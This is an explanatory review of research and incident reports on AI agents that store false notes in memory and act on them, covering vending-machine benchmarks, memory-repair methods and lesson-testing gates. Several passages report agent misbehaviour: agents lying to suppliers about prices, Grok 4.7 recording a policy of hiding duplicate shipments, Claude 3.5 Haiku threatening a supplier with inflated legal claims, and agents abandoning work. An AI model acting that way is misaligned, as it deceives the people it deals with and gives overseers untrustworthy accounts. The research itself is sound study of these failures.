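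A second agent was less useful as a check. The developers gave Claudius a manager, Seymour Cash, to enforce financial discipline, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because the two ran on the same model. Some nights the agents spent hours congratulating each other. In one exchange, Claudius credited the business with an "infinite pipeline" on four continents and counted 27 notes documenting the achievement. If those notes existed, they probably contained many false claims, but there is no report of either agent acting on them.

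### Vending-Bench and the missing deliveries

Before opening the real shop, Andon Labs had built a simulated one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and charged it $2 a day to operate the machine. The agent found suppliers with a search engine and ordered from them by email, and another language model wrote the suppliers' replies. A sub-agent handled the simulated physical tasks, such as stocking the machine and collecting cash. Each day the simulation calculated sales from the prices, weather, season and day of the week. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

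In most runs the agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, it had a scratchpad for free text, a store of labelled values, and a database that it could search by meaning, all without size limits. The one human who tried the task used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long daily summary of the stock, the sales and whether it had been a good day, but never reread any of these summaries.

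Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, well above the human's $844. Yet every model had runs that collapsed, usually in the same way. A supplier confirmed an order and gave a delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock the machine. The goods often came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported errors. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the arrival email or checking the storage again that evening. Instead, it came up with explanations for the errors that still assumed the goods had arrived.

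In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the system had failed. It also believed that ten days without sales would end the business, when the rule concerned unpaid fees. It announced that it was closing, then saw the $2 fee still leaving its account. The fee was good evidence that the business was still open, but the model believed the business no longer existed, so it took the charge for theft and wrote to the FBI. From then on it answered every prompt to continue by saying the business was dead, until it stopped producing text.

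Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, after checking its storage once, before the goods arrived. While the goods sat in storage, it wrote to the supplier every day and shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. At one point it demanded $30,926.50, including $154 for 77 days of fees, and it later put the damage at $54,520.50.

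These cases don't fully meet the test, because the published excerpts show the false beliefs in emails and in the agents' replies, not in the scratchpad or the databases. If Sonnet never read its scratchpad, the scratchpad can hardly have sustained its belief. More likely, the agent's recent output did. Haiku's context window filled after 32 days on average, so by day 77 the original order and the failed check had probably dropped out of it, while the previous day's angry email was still there. An agent that rereads an email to a supplier every day can use it as a note.

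Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover. It declared its business a failure early on and wrote hundreds of messages complaining or asking for something else to do. Eventually it reread an old email announcing the delivery and noticed from the date that the email had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. It sent the sub-agent to try again and made some sales.

### Full context windows and the collapse of sales

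Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length could not alone explain the models' decline. For each of nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the context window filled up, and found almost no correlation (0.167).

This correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, 86 days before its context was full. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models' averages is about 0.81. Even that would not show that full context windows cause collapses, because both are timed in simulated days, and a model that does less each day will tend to fill its context later and collapse later.

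The timing of the failures is better evidence. If longer input caused them, models should fail while their context windows are filling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, and o3-mini for 34, whereas Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, runs with a 60,000-token window went worse than runs with 10,000 or 30,000 tokens, though the agents used their memory tools about equally often in all three. This is perhaps because the larger window also kept more old mistakes and irrelevant detail, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

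### Vending-Bench 2 and its results in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder than the original Vending-Bench. It runs for a simulated year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and scores agents only on the money in the bank at the end. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

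Models have improved greatly. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was ending the simulated year with $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Models could still earn much more, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

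Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled the original paper, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. It then suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were staged, which was partly right, as the benchmark includes both on purpose. But it placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. 新智元 adds that the model's memory also fell behind, and that Andon Labs considers caution only part of the reason for its low score.

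The best models no longer break down halfway through the year. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate throughout. Smaller memory errors are still common. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs looked for lies that models told to suppliers. Because models "misremember prices all the time", it counted a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the context window at that moment, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. It is unknown how many of the other false prices came from the agents' notes.

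In the same tests, Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. Checking the notes for accuracy would not catch this harmful entry, because it is an instruction rather than a factual claim.

### A chat agent that stored its own invention

The clearest case of a false record comes from חן's *Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact*, a developer's account of a personal chat agent. In April 2026, the developer asked the agent about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model announced earlier that month. The agent's usual model, which ran on the developer's own machine, was timing out, so the question went to Claude Sonnet. Sonnet answered that Claude Mythos was folklore and not a real model.

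A separate part of the agent then summarised the conversation and saved statements from it in a database. Three of them were differently worded claims that Claude Mythos did not exist, each labelled "fact". The database listed their source only as "summary". Four days later, the developer asked again in a new session and got the same false answer. The developer objected, and because the objection contained the word "memory", the agent sent the question to the part that looks up stored facts, which returned the false entries.

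Whether the stored entries caused the second answer is less clear. Sonnet had already denied that Claude Mythos existed when the database contained nothing about it, and it might well have done so again without the entries. The developer would have had to remove them and repeat the question to find out. The next exchange is stronger evidence, because the agent used its own earlier mistake to answer a correct objection.

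חן had planned for the local model to check claims before the agent stored them, but when that model failed, the agent stored them anyway. The developer first made the agent search the web for terms it didn't fully understand, which reduced the errors but did not end them. One reader suggested storing a claim as fact only if the model is confident in it, and marking it as unconfirmed otherwise. Another replied that the agent would still have stored the denial as fact, because Sonnet had stated it confidently.

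All of this comes from a single report, though it is detailed and reproduces the database rows. In a comment under the post, another developer describes two agents that shared a database, one of which began to fill it with invented settings. If this account is accurate, the other agent had access to false notes it hadn't written, but the developer doesn't say what either agent did with them.

### Correct lessons that a coding agent did not follow

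A correct note can also make no difference. In *Memory Isn't Learning* (2026), the programmer Meiklejohn describes building a social app for concertgoers with Claude. Claude wrote a background process to mark each show as live when it started, but the process misread the database's date format and did nothing. Meiklejohn and Claude fixed it during a concert. The next day, Claude copied the broken pattern into a new feature and removed the fix from the old one. The next repair left one of the two features broken for several more days.

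After each failure, either Meiklejohn added a rule to the project's instruction file or Claude saved a lesson in its memory. The instruction file grew to more than 500 lines. The lessons were sound: wait for the automatic tests, never send changes directly to the main version of the code, and test whether a feature works instead of only reading its code. By Meiklejohn's count, the memory system prevented no mistakes.

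This account mixes two different failures: Claude not saving a lesson, and Claude ignoring a lesson it had saved. After the trouble with the live shows, Claude recorded nothing about skipping tests or changing the main version directly, and four days later it did both. Meiklejohn also writes that Claude saved a note against changing the main version directly and then changed it directly in the same session, but in the detailed description of the incident the note comes after the change. The evidence for missing lessons is therefore stronger than the evidence for ignored ones. A count of zero prevented mistakes is also hard to verify, since programmers rarely notice a mistake that a note has prevented.

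This too is a single report. The chat agent relied on a stored claim that was wrong, whereas this agent had at least some stored rules that were right, and they seem to have had little effect. One possible reason is that a false fact often gives an agent an answer when it needs one, while following a rule such as "wait for the tests" means stopping when it is about to finish.

Even accurate notes may do harm as they accumulate. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) is a field report from a small Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen agents, each of which reads its own files at the start of every session. Over about twenty sessions, one agent's status file turned into a log of its mistakes. The people in charge found this agent hesitant and defensive, and coaching did not help. They suspected a loop in which the agent read about its failures, acted timidly, was corrected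 again and logged the correction. They ran no controlled test, and an agent that makes many mistakes would produce both the log and the corrections even without such a loop.

The business also found a simpler error. An outdated line in one agent's file led it to give the same wrong answer confidently three times in one session. The line was presumably true when written, rather than made up.

### What ended each error

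| Case | Where the false claim was | What the agent did with it | What ended the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius, invented meeting | notes | explained its behaviour to staff | no reported correction |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed business | emails and replies | refused to go on | nothing |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, missing goods | emails and instructions | threatened the supplier | nothing |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, failed business | replies | stopped working | the date on an email |
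| Chat agent, Claude Mythos | database of facts | repeated the claim and defended it | a person who read the database |
| Calligraphy business, outdated line | session file | gave three wrong answers | the original source, each time |

The coding agent isn't in the table because its notes were correct. A person caught its mistakes too, usually after they had reached users.

Resets did not end any of these errors. The chat agent began a new session with an empty context window, but the false claim was still in its database. In Vending-Bench, old text continually dropped out of the context window, but Haiku restated its grievance every day, so the window always contained a recent copy. A reset can remove an error only if the error does not appear in what the agent reads next.

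Outside facts corrected an agent's mistaken belief when the agent examined them with the right question in mind. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the email that settled the matter long before it compared the dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw the daily fee, which directly contradicted its belief, but explained it away.

Telling the agents about their mistakes did not reliably help either. Claudius became hostile when an employee said that Sarah didn't exist, and the chat agent cited entries from its own database when its developer objected. The developer found the cause only by reading the database, which required knowing where the agent kept its record and being able to read it.

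## How a guess is written down as a fact and survives rewriting

Nothing in the chat agent's stored claims that Claude Mythos did not exist showed that they began as one unsupported answer. An agent can write such a note because it misread something, relied on background knowledge that didn't fit the task, left the doubts and evidence out of a summary, or drew a lesson broader than its case supports. Often a note has several of these causes.

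### Four sources of false notes

The simplest source of a false note is a misread observation. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps records of the photos a user shares. It recorded a wallflower as frangipani. When the user later asked which photos showed frangipani, the assistant found this record, cited it and returned the wrong photo. The answer followed correctly from the record, so checking the reasoning would not have exposed the mistake.

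An agent can write a false note from background knowledge alone, without observing anything. Gemini did this when it searched for the TEA in Pokémon Blue. The knowledge was accurate for another game, so nothing about it looked wrong.

When an agent summarizes its notes, it may also cut words such as "perhaps" and "according to Anna", because they take up space without seeming to carry content. Lessons carry a further risk because they guide what the agent does in cases it hasn't met yet. If the agent records a lesson without the conditions under which it worked, it may apply the lesson where it does harm.

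These edits build on one another. Suppose an agent uploads reports to a client's website over an unstable connection, and one upload fails twice.

| Edit | The note afterwards | What a later reader has lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | "3 March: upload of the Leeds report (40 MB) to the client's site failed twice, 'connection lost'. Cause unknown. See upload log." | nothing important |
| Misread observation | "3 March: the client's site rejected the Leeds report (40 MB) twice. Cause unknown. See upload log." | the sign that the connection had dropped |
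| Background knowledge | "3 March: the client's site rejected the Leeds report (40 MB) twice, perhaps because of a 25 MB limit. See upload log." | the fact that the 25 MB figure came from other websites |
| Summary | "The client's site has a 25 MB upload limit." | the doubt, the two attempts and the pointer to the log |
| Broad lesson | "Always split files into parts under 25 MB before uploading them." | the one website that the guess was about |

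Before the summary was written, a careful reader could open the log and find "connection lost". Someone reading the summary has no reason to suspect that a log exists, and the final lesson no longer contains a claim about the client's site that anyone could check.

### How summaries turn hearsay into fact

Kwon measured how often memory entries lose the details that show how far to trust a claim. The people who labelled the entries did not know where each one came from. According to *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), which cites the study, 55% of the entries based on hearsay in conversation lost these details, compared with 7% of those based on business email. An unmodified copy of mem0, a software package that gives agents a memory, also lost such details.

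Ordinary fact-checking tends to miss this because, as *FACTWASH* (2026) explains, the usual measures check for statements that the source never contained. If a colleague said that a server might be down and the note records that it is down, the claim still comes from the source, but the uncertainty has been dropped. A factuality score can therefore count the note as correct.

The wording then affects what the agent does. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a memory system rewrites a casual, hedged remark as a confident statement with a date, and the agent acts on it by granting someone access without authorisation. The agent responds to the confidence of the wording, whatever the source. This can happen without anyone lying, because the remark may have been true at the time and then become outdated without the correction reaching the memory store.

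A result from information theory explains why the agent can't repair such a note by rewording it. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies it to memory as follows. Let *X* be the original text, *Z* = *g*(*X*) the compressed version, and *A* the answer to some later question. Then

*I*(*A*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The compressed version can never hold more information about the answer than the original did. In the upload example, let *A* be the answer to "Did the agent ever test the size limit?" The summary holds no information about this, so rewriting it cannot recover the answer. The agent has to go back to the log or try a large file.

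Summaries can still be useful despite the inequality, since a short note can be easier to use than a long log and the omitted details may never matter. However, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that when a model condenses text, exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules are lost first. Exceptions show where a rule stops applying, so ordinary compression also tends to make lessons broader.

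One possible repair is to record how well established a claim is in a separate, labelled field. *Explicit, Not Longer* starts from the hypothesis that a model drops "reportedly" because it treats the word as phrasing, but would keep the same information in a labelled field because it would treat that as content. This would require only a change to the prompt and no extra model calls. But the field helps only if the agent recognises that a claim is uncertain. The assistant that mistook a wallflower for frangipani would presumably have recorded high confidence, and Kimi K3 labelled its false claim about roadside trees "hard-won". *Manufactured Confidence* concludes that no important decision should rest on a single memory, and that only a second source lets the agent tell a good claim from a bad one.

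### What happened to errors planted in memory

In most cases of false notes, it is unclear whether the note caused the later mistake. To test this, Jiang and colleagues planted errors. They used conversations from Mem-Gallery, a benchmark in which a user shares text and pictures over many sessions. The model, Qwen3-VL-30B, writes a record after each turn, merges it with an earlier record if both are about the same thing, and later retrieves records to answer questions.

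The researchers chose questions that the system answered correctly and edited the records that held the evidence. They either replaced the fact with a plausible wrong value (a distortion) or removed it (an omission). They kept an edit only if the altered records no longer supported the right answer but still supported answers to other questions about the same turns. Then they ran the rest of the conversation, with all its merges, and asked the question again.

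Changing any text can affect a model's later output, even if the facts stay the same. As a control, the researchers therefore reordered the sentences in the same records and reran the conversation.

| Planted error | Cases | Still in memory at the end | Wrong answers | Wrong answers in controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value (distortion) | 133 | 80% | 45% | 2% |
| Missing fact (omission) | 130 | 65% | 28% | 3% |
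| Picture misdescribed but kept | 12 | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| Picture and its description removed | 12 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Fact lost in a later merge | 11 | 73% | 45% | 0% |

The researchers tested whether an error was still in memory by asking the model the question using only the altered records and those they had been merged into. In 80% of the distortions, no later merge had restored the correct value. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion, the model quoted an affected record as evidence. Restoring only the missing or altered fact in the final memory corrected 209 of the 267 wrong answers in the experiment. All but three of the other 58 were chance changes or also occurred in the controls.

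Distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points over the controls when no other record or picture held the true value, but by only 10 points when one did. Few of the errors from misdescribed pictures lasted, perhaps because the model could look at the picture again, although 12 cases are too few to be sure.

The experiment shows the effect of a false record, but not how often agents write one. To investigate that, Jiang and colleagues examined 467 natural failures of a smaller model and traced 394 to a specific stage. Of these, 18% came from writing, 10% from updating and 34% from retrieval. In the remaining 38%, the model had the right evidence but answered wrongly. False or missing records are therefore a substantial cause of errors in this system, though not the main one.

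Jiang and colleagues built a repair method, also called MemDoctor, on these findings. After each answer, the model works backwards, checking whether the retrieved records contain the facts it needs, then whether other records do, then whether an earlier version of a record did. If none do, it rewrites the record from the original conversation. The software accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in memory.

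In one test, the researchers removed a figure from a record about shipping, leaving only the claim that a well-placed warehouse cuts delivery time "by a significant amount". The model at first accepted this as an adequate answer. A separate check found that the amount was missing, and the figure, 20–40%, was recovered from the original conversation.

A wrong number leaves no gap that would reveal the error. When the model wasn't told that its answer was wrong, it missed two thirds of the distortions. Overall, the method raised the smaller model's accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%, correcting 94 wrong answers but making 44 right ones wrong. Jiang and colleagues conclude that when every record and every earlier version contain the same false value, finding the error probably requires information from outside the memory.

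### False claims that pass from one version to the next

In the MemDoctor experiments, a record changed only when the system merged something into it. Many agents instead keep one running summary and rewrite it after every step, which gives each false claim many more chances to disappear or to be copied. *KEEPER* describes this kind of memory with the formula

*p*ₜ = *f*(*g*, *p*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ).

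The new memory *p*ₜ depends on the current subtask *g*, the previous memory *p*ₜ₋₁, the last action *a*ₜ₋₁ and the new observation *o*ₜ. Earlier observations can affect it only through the previous memory. If that memory wrongly lists a step as finished, and the new observation is unrelated to the step, the model has no reason to change the entry.

*KEEPER* defines "self-consistency bias" as the persistence of claims that were already wrong in the incoming memory. The term does not cover the creation of new errors. Agreement between two versions of a memory is weak evidence that either is true, because the second may have been copied from the first.

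The paper follows two false claims through one episode. The agent was in a kitchen with an empty metal pot, but its memory recorded that it was in a bathroom and that the pot contained an unknown substance. At the next update, the model corrected only the location, even though the observation contradicted both claims. It repeated the claim about the pot over several updates, although each observation showed an empty pot. The claim then became vague and finally disappeared, but the memory never recorded that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the location became wrong again.

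This persistence is stronger than the formula alone would predict, because the model had the contrary evidence. But the researchers picked the episode after seeing it, and it comes from a small, 3-billion-parameter model. The episode shows that such errors can outlast repeated correction, but not how often they do.

*KEEPER* also compares ways of training a model to write better memories. One penalises the model when a small change to the old memory causes a larger change in its internal representation of the new one, so an error should have less influence on the next version. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, this raised the average score from 45.2 to 48.6. Training the model to predict rewards did slightly better, at 49.0. Neither score measures whether false claims disappeared sooner. A model that relies less on its old memory may also forget true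 information, so a test would need to count both surviving errors and lost facts.

### Context collapse and the repair by separate entries

Rewriting can also erase most of an agent's memory in one step. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. After each task, the model rewrote its entire collection of strategies. By step 60 the collection had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the same model's 63.7% with no collection.

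The researchers call this context collapse. It is mainly a loss of true notes, but it is also relevant to false ones, because losing notes would only explain a return to 63.7%, and the agent did worse than that. The few remaining lines may have been so general that they misled it, though a single drop in one run isn't enough to establish this.

A method called ACE avoids full rewrites. It stores each strategy as a separate entry with an identifier and counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One call to the model solves the task, another draws lessons from the result, and a third turns these into a few new entries. Ordinary software, not a language model, then merges them into the collection. On agent benchmarks, ACE beat the methods it was compared with by an average of 10.6%.

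Separate entries prevent one bad rewrite from erasing everything and preserve each note's original wording. They also protect false notes. An entry such as "Always split files into parts under 25 MB" would stay unchanged until the counters or a later clean-up removed it, and the counters depend on the agent noticing that the entry misled it.

### Memories that get worse as they grow

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether gradual rewriting does damage even when everything the model learns from is correct. They used ARC-AGI-style puzzles, where the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a collection of lessons after each. After ten rounds,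 it solved only a little over half of the same puzzles.

When the model instead drew its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle. Both cases used the same evidence, so the way the model processed it caused the damage.

A larger test supports a more cautious conclusion. On 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory, its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. After the tenth round, it failed all ten attempts on 13 of the 33 puzzles.

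The researchers then varied what the model could do with its earlier lessons, while giving it the same solutions in the same order.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Read and rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Read earlier lessons and add new ones | 50.0% |
| Read earlier lessons, add new ones and delete old ones | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
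| Use the raw trajectories, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Forbidding the model to edit old lessons, while still letting it delete them, raised accuracy by about 21 points. Among the versions that only added lessons, hiding the earlier ones from the model raised accuracy by 20 points. The second result is direct evidence of feedback between notes, because the model wrote better lessons when it couldn't see its previous ones. Even then, accuracy stayed 6.6 points below accuracy with raw trajectories. The researchers attribute this gap to what the model lost when it first turned a solution into a lesson.

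The problem also occurred when four stronger models were free to inspect, revise and delete their own notes. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and fell back to 48%, so its notes still helped at the end. GLM 5.2 lost its entire gain, and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished ten points below its score without memory. The length of the notes probably did not cause the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

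The researchers read the notes to check whether they were false, because accuracy could also have fallen if the notes had only become vague. Some lessons mixed up different kinds of puzzle, and others had lost the conditions under which they applied. In ScienceWorld, a model acting as judge found about five times as many overgeneralised notes in a memory built up over 15 tasks as in memories built separately for each task. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now". Deleting only that routine improved the results.

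Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the raw trajectories and turning them into lessons only selectively. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, GPT-5.4-Mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 79% with lessons from ACE and 90% with the raw trajectories. Lessons sometimes worked better, as on AppWorld, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with trajectories. Trajectories also keep piling up, so an agent that works for months will eventually have to condense them or leave most of them unread.

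### Testing a lesson before storing it

If an agent has to write lessons, it can at least try them out first. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, began with a preliminary study of lessons that an agent writes freely after a task. They added one lesson at a time to the agent's memory and measured the change in its average score:

Δ = average of (score with the lesson − score without it).

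They calculated this for the original task and its close variants, new tasks that called for the same approach, boundary cases that looked similar but called for a different one, and tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons helped with the new tasks but did harm in the boundary cases. Broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones, both in the boundary cases and on tasks the agent had already solved. Errors still built up as the agent added more lessons, even when it stored only those that improved the original task.

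Some harmful lessons were sound ideas stated too broadly. After a calendar task, one agent proposed that whenever a request mentions "reschedule", it should edit the existing event instead of creating a new one. This works for moving a meeting but fails when the user wants a second event, a cancellation or a change to a reminder.

Tang and colleagues' method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, treats each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent has to state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what result to expect and which verifier will check it. A verifier here is something like a software test or a database check that scores the outcome. The system then applies the lesson temporarily and runs three sets of tests:

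- 8 new tasks where the lesson should help
- 16 attempts to make it fail, including boundary cases and misleading lookalikes
- 16 tasks that the agent could already do

To enter the store, a lesson must raise the average score on the new tasks by at least 3 percentage points, fail in no more than 5% of the 16 attempts to break it, and lower the average score on old tasks by no more than 1 point. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a lesson has to survive all 16 attempts. If it helps but fails in a way that a narrower condition could prevent, the system revises the condition once and tests the lesson again.

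The calendar lesson improved performance on new tasks by 10.4 points but failed 3 of the 16 tests designed to break it. The system then narrowed the lesson to cases where exactly one matching event exists and the user explicitly asks to change its time. The revised lesson passed all 16 tests, but its benefit fell to 7.6 points because it applied less often.

### Results and cost of the gate

When both used DeepSeek-V3.1, the method completed 78.8% of AppWorld tasks and ACE completed 68.2%. On WebArena, which tests agents on realistic websites, the method scored 39.8% and ACE scored 26.4%. Of the lessons each method stored, 3.6% later proved harmful with the gate and 7.9% with ACE.

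With the full gate, 3.6% of lessons were harmful, and removing parts of it raised that share. It rose to 10.6% without the attempts to make lessons fail, and to 9.4% when a language model judged the results instead of the verifiers. It was highest, at 11.3%, when the agent stored free-form text without stating the lesson's conditions and expected effect. This suggests that writing down the scope helps in itself, besides making the tests possible.

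In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had improved results on the new tasks enough to qualify, although an agent that judged lessons only by whether they helped would have stored them. On average, these 101 lessons failed in almost 23% of the attempts to break them.

This testing can require up to 240 extra task runs after a single task if the system reuses no earlier results. The default settings allow three candidate lessons per task and 40 tests for each, and each test compares the agent with and without the lesson. Tang and colleagues found that settings with 20 to 40 verifier calls per candidate gave a good balance of benefit and harm. Their reported experiments, including the methods used for comparison, took about 555,000 language model calls and 841,000 verifier calls.

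Sixteen tests give only moderate assurance. A lesson that fails in 10% of such cases still has about a 19% chance of passing all 16 (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.185). To be 95% confident that a lesson fails in less than 5% of cases, one would need 59 tests without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate that accounts for this uncertainty, but their default gate uses the measured rates directly.

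### False notes that the gate cannot catch

The gate works only where a verifier exists, and Tang and colleagues exclude tasks without one. It therefore can't screen many of the false notes in earlier cases. A software test could not have detected that Claudius's meeting with security never happened, or that an assistant had written down the wrong birthday. An agent could instead store only the claims on which several of its own answers agree, or grade the result itself, but both methods can repeat the original mistake.

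A verifier also checks whether a lesson works, not whether the reason behind it is true. In the upload example, splitting files would help because small parts are more likely to get through before the connection drops. The lesson could pass every test while the agent still believed in a 25 MB limit that doesn't exist. The false belief would do no damage until the agent used it for something else, such as telling the client to change their website's settings.

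Tests can also miss the situations in which the agent will use a lesson. Tang and colleagues' guarantee covers only cases like those the system tested, so the failure rate may be higher if real use differs or the world changes after the test. The system therefore monitors its stored lessons and stops using those that repeatedly fail to have their expected effect. Without this monitoring, the rate of such failures rose from 3.1% to 10.6%. But as with the avoided API call, monitoring can miss a false lesson that the agent always follows, because an agent that splits every file will never see a large one arrive intact.

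## How often an agent copies its notes and where the store ends up

A false note in the store does further damage only if the agent repeats it. How often that happens depends on the model, what the model already knows, and how many other notes agree with it. If the agent writes its answers back into the store, each repetition makes the next one more likely, and a few early answers can determine whether the store ends up mostly true or mostly false.

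### Why a model follows the text in its context

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from everything before it. In most documents, earlier statements are a good guide to later ones, so the model learns to rely on them. If page one of a report gives a company's revenue as $68 million, page ten probably gives the same figure, even if the model has read a different one elsewhere. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) links this reliance to models' ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Models rely on earlier text in the same way whether it is true or false.

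A model's trained knowledge competes with its context, but studies disagree on how strongly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In one, researchers replaced a name in a passage with another, and models kept to the answer from their training 47% of the time. In the other, the passage argued fluently for a false claim, and models followed it 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. The quantity of evidence also matters, since models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. In another study the paper cites, GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on tasks that called for its trained knowledge, but only 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction. An agent's notes are usually fluent and plausible, and several of them may repeat the same claim.

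*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context influenced models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted a model's resistance to context better than the fact's popularity did. This is a problem for agents, which need notes most for things that change.

There seems to be no simple internal adjustment that would make a model rely less on its notes. Earlier work identified attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that favour either the context or memorised facts. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later research found that these heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes slightly, so adjusting one head may not reliably make the model favour either source.

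### Earlier errors raise the rate of new ones

Context can also affect a model's accuracy even when it doesn't contain the wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

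The models also became less accurate on each turn as the task went on. Either the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so an early error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

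The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at that turn when the history had no errors, so length alone does not explain why they got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model generates the most likely continuation of its context, which is another mistake when the context is full of them.

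Asking the models to recheck their totals at every turn gave mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked much better, which suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent's summary serves a similar purpose if it is accurate.

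Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' annotations of failures on three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates based on descriptions of what went wrong, and such descriptions can't establish that one error caused the next.

### Reasoning models are less affected, but not immune

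Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning in the running-total task, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. The setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

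Later work found that this protection is incomplete. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, with failed attempts in the context. Accuracy fell most for the smaller open-weight models, but it also fell for frontier models. The new solutions resembled the failed ones, and telling the models that a draft was incorrect generally did not stop them from repeating similar errors. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its answers got worse. The two results may differ because a failed attempt at the same problem includes reasoning that the model can reuse, not just a number like an old running total.

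*Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers to hard multiple-choice science questions in the context of seven open-weight models. When the models then answered wrongly, they often chose one of the same wrong answers, and they became more susceptible as the number of earlier mistakes grew. The researchers had picked these wrong answers at random, so the models were not just making mistakes they would have made anyway. The models also became more confident after seeing answers in the context, including incorrect ones, so an agent's confidence is a poor test of whether a note it has just read is correct.

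*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) helps to separate copying from distraction in small models. Showing a small code model its own failed program lowered its success rate by 6.1 percentage points compared with letting it start afresh, while adding a similar amount of code from solved tasks did no harm. The disadvantage disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters.

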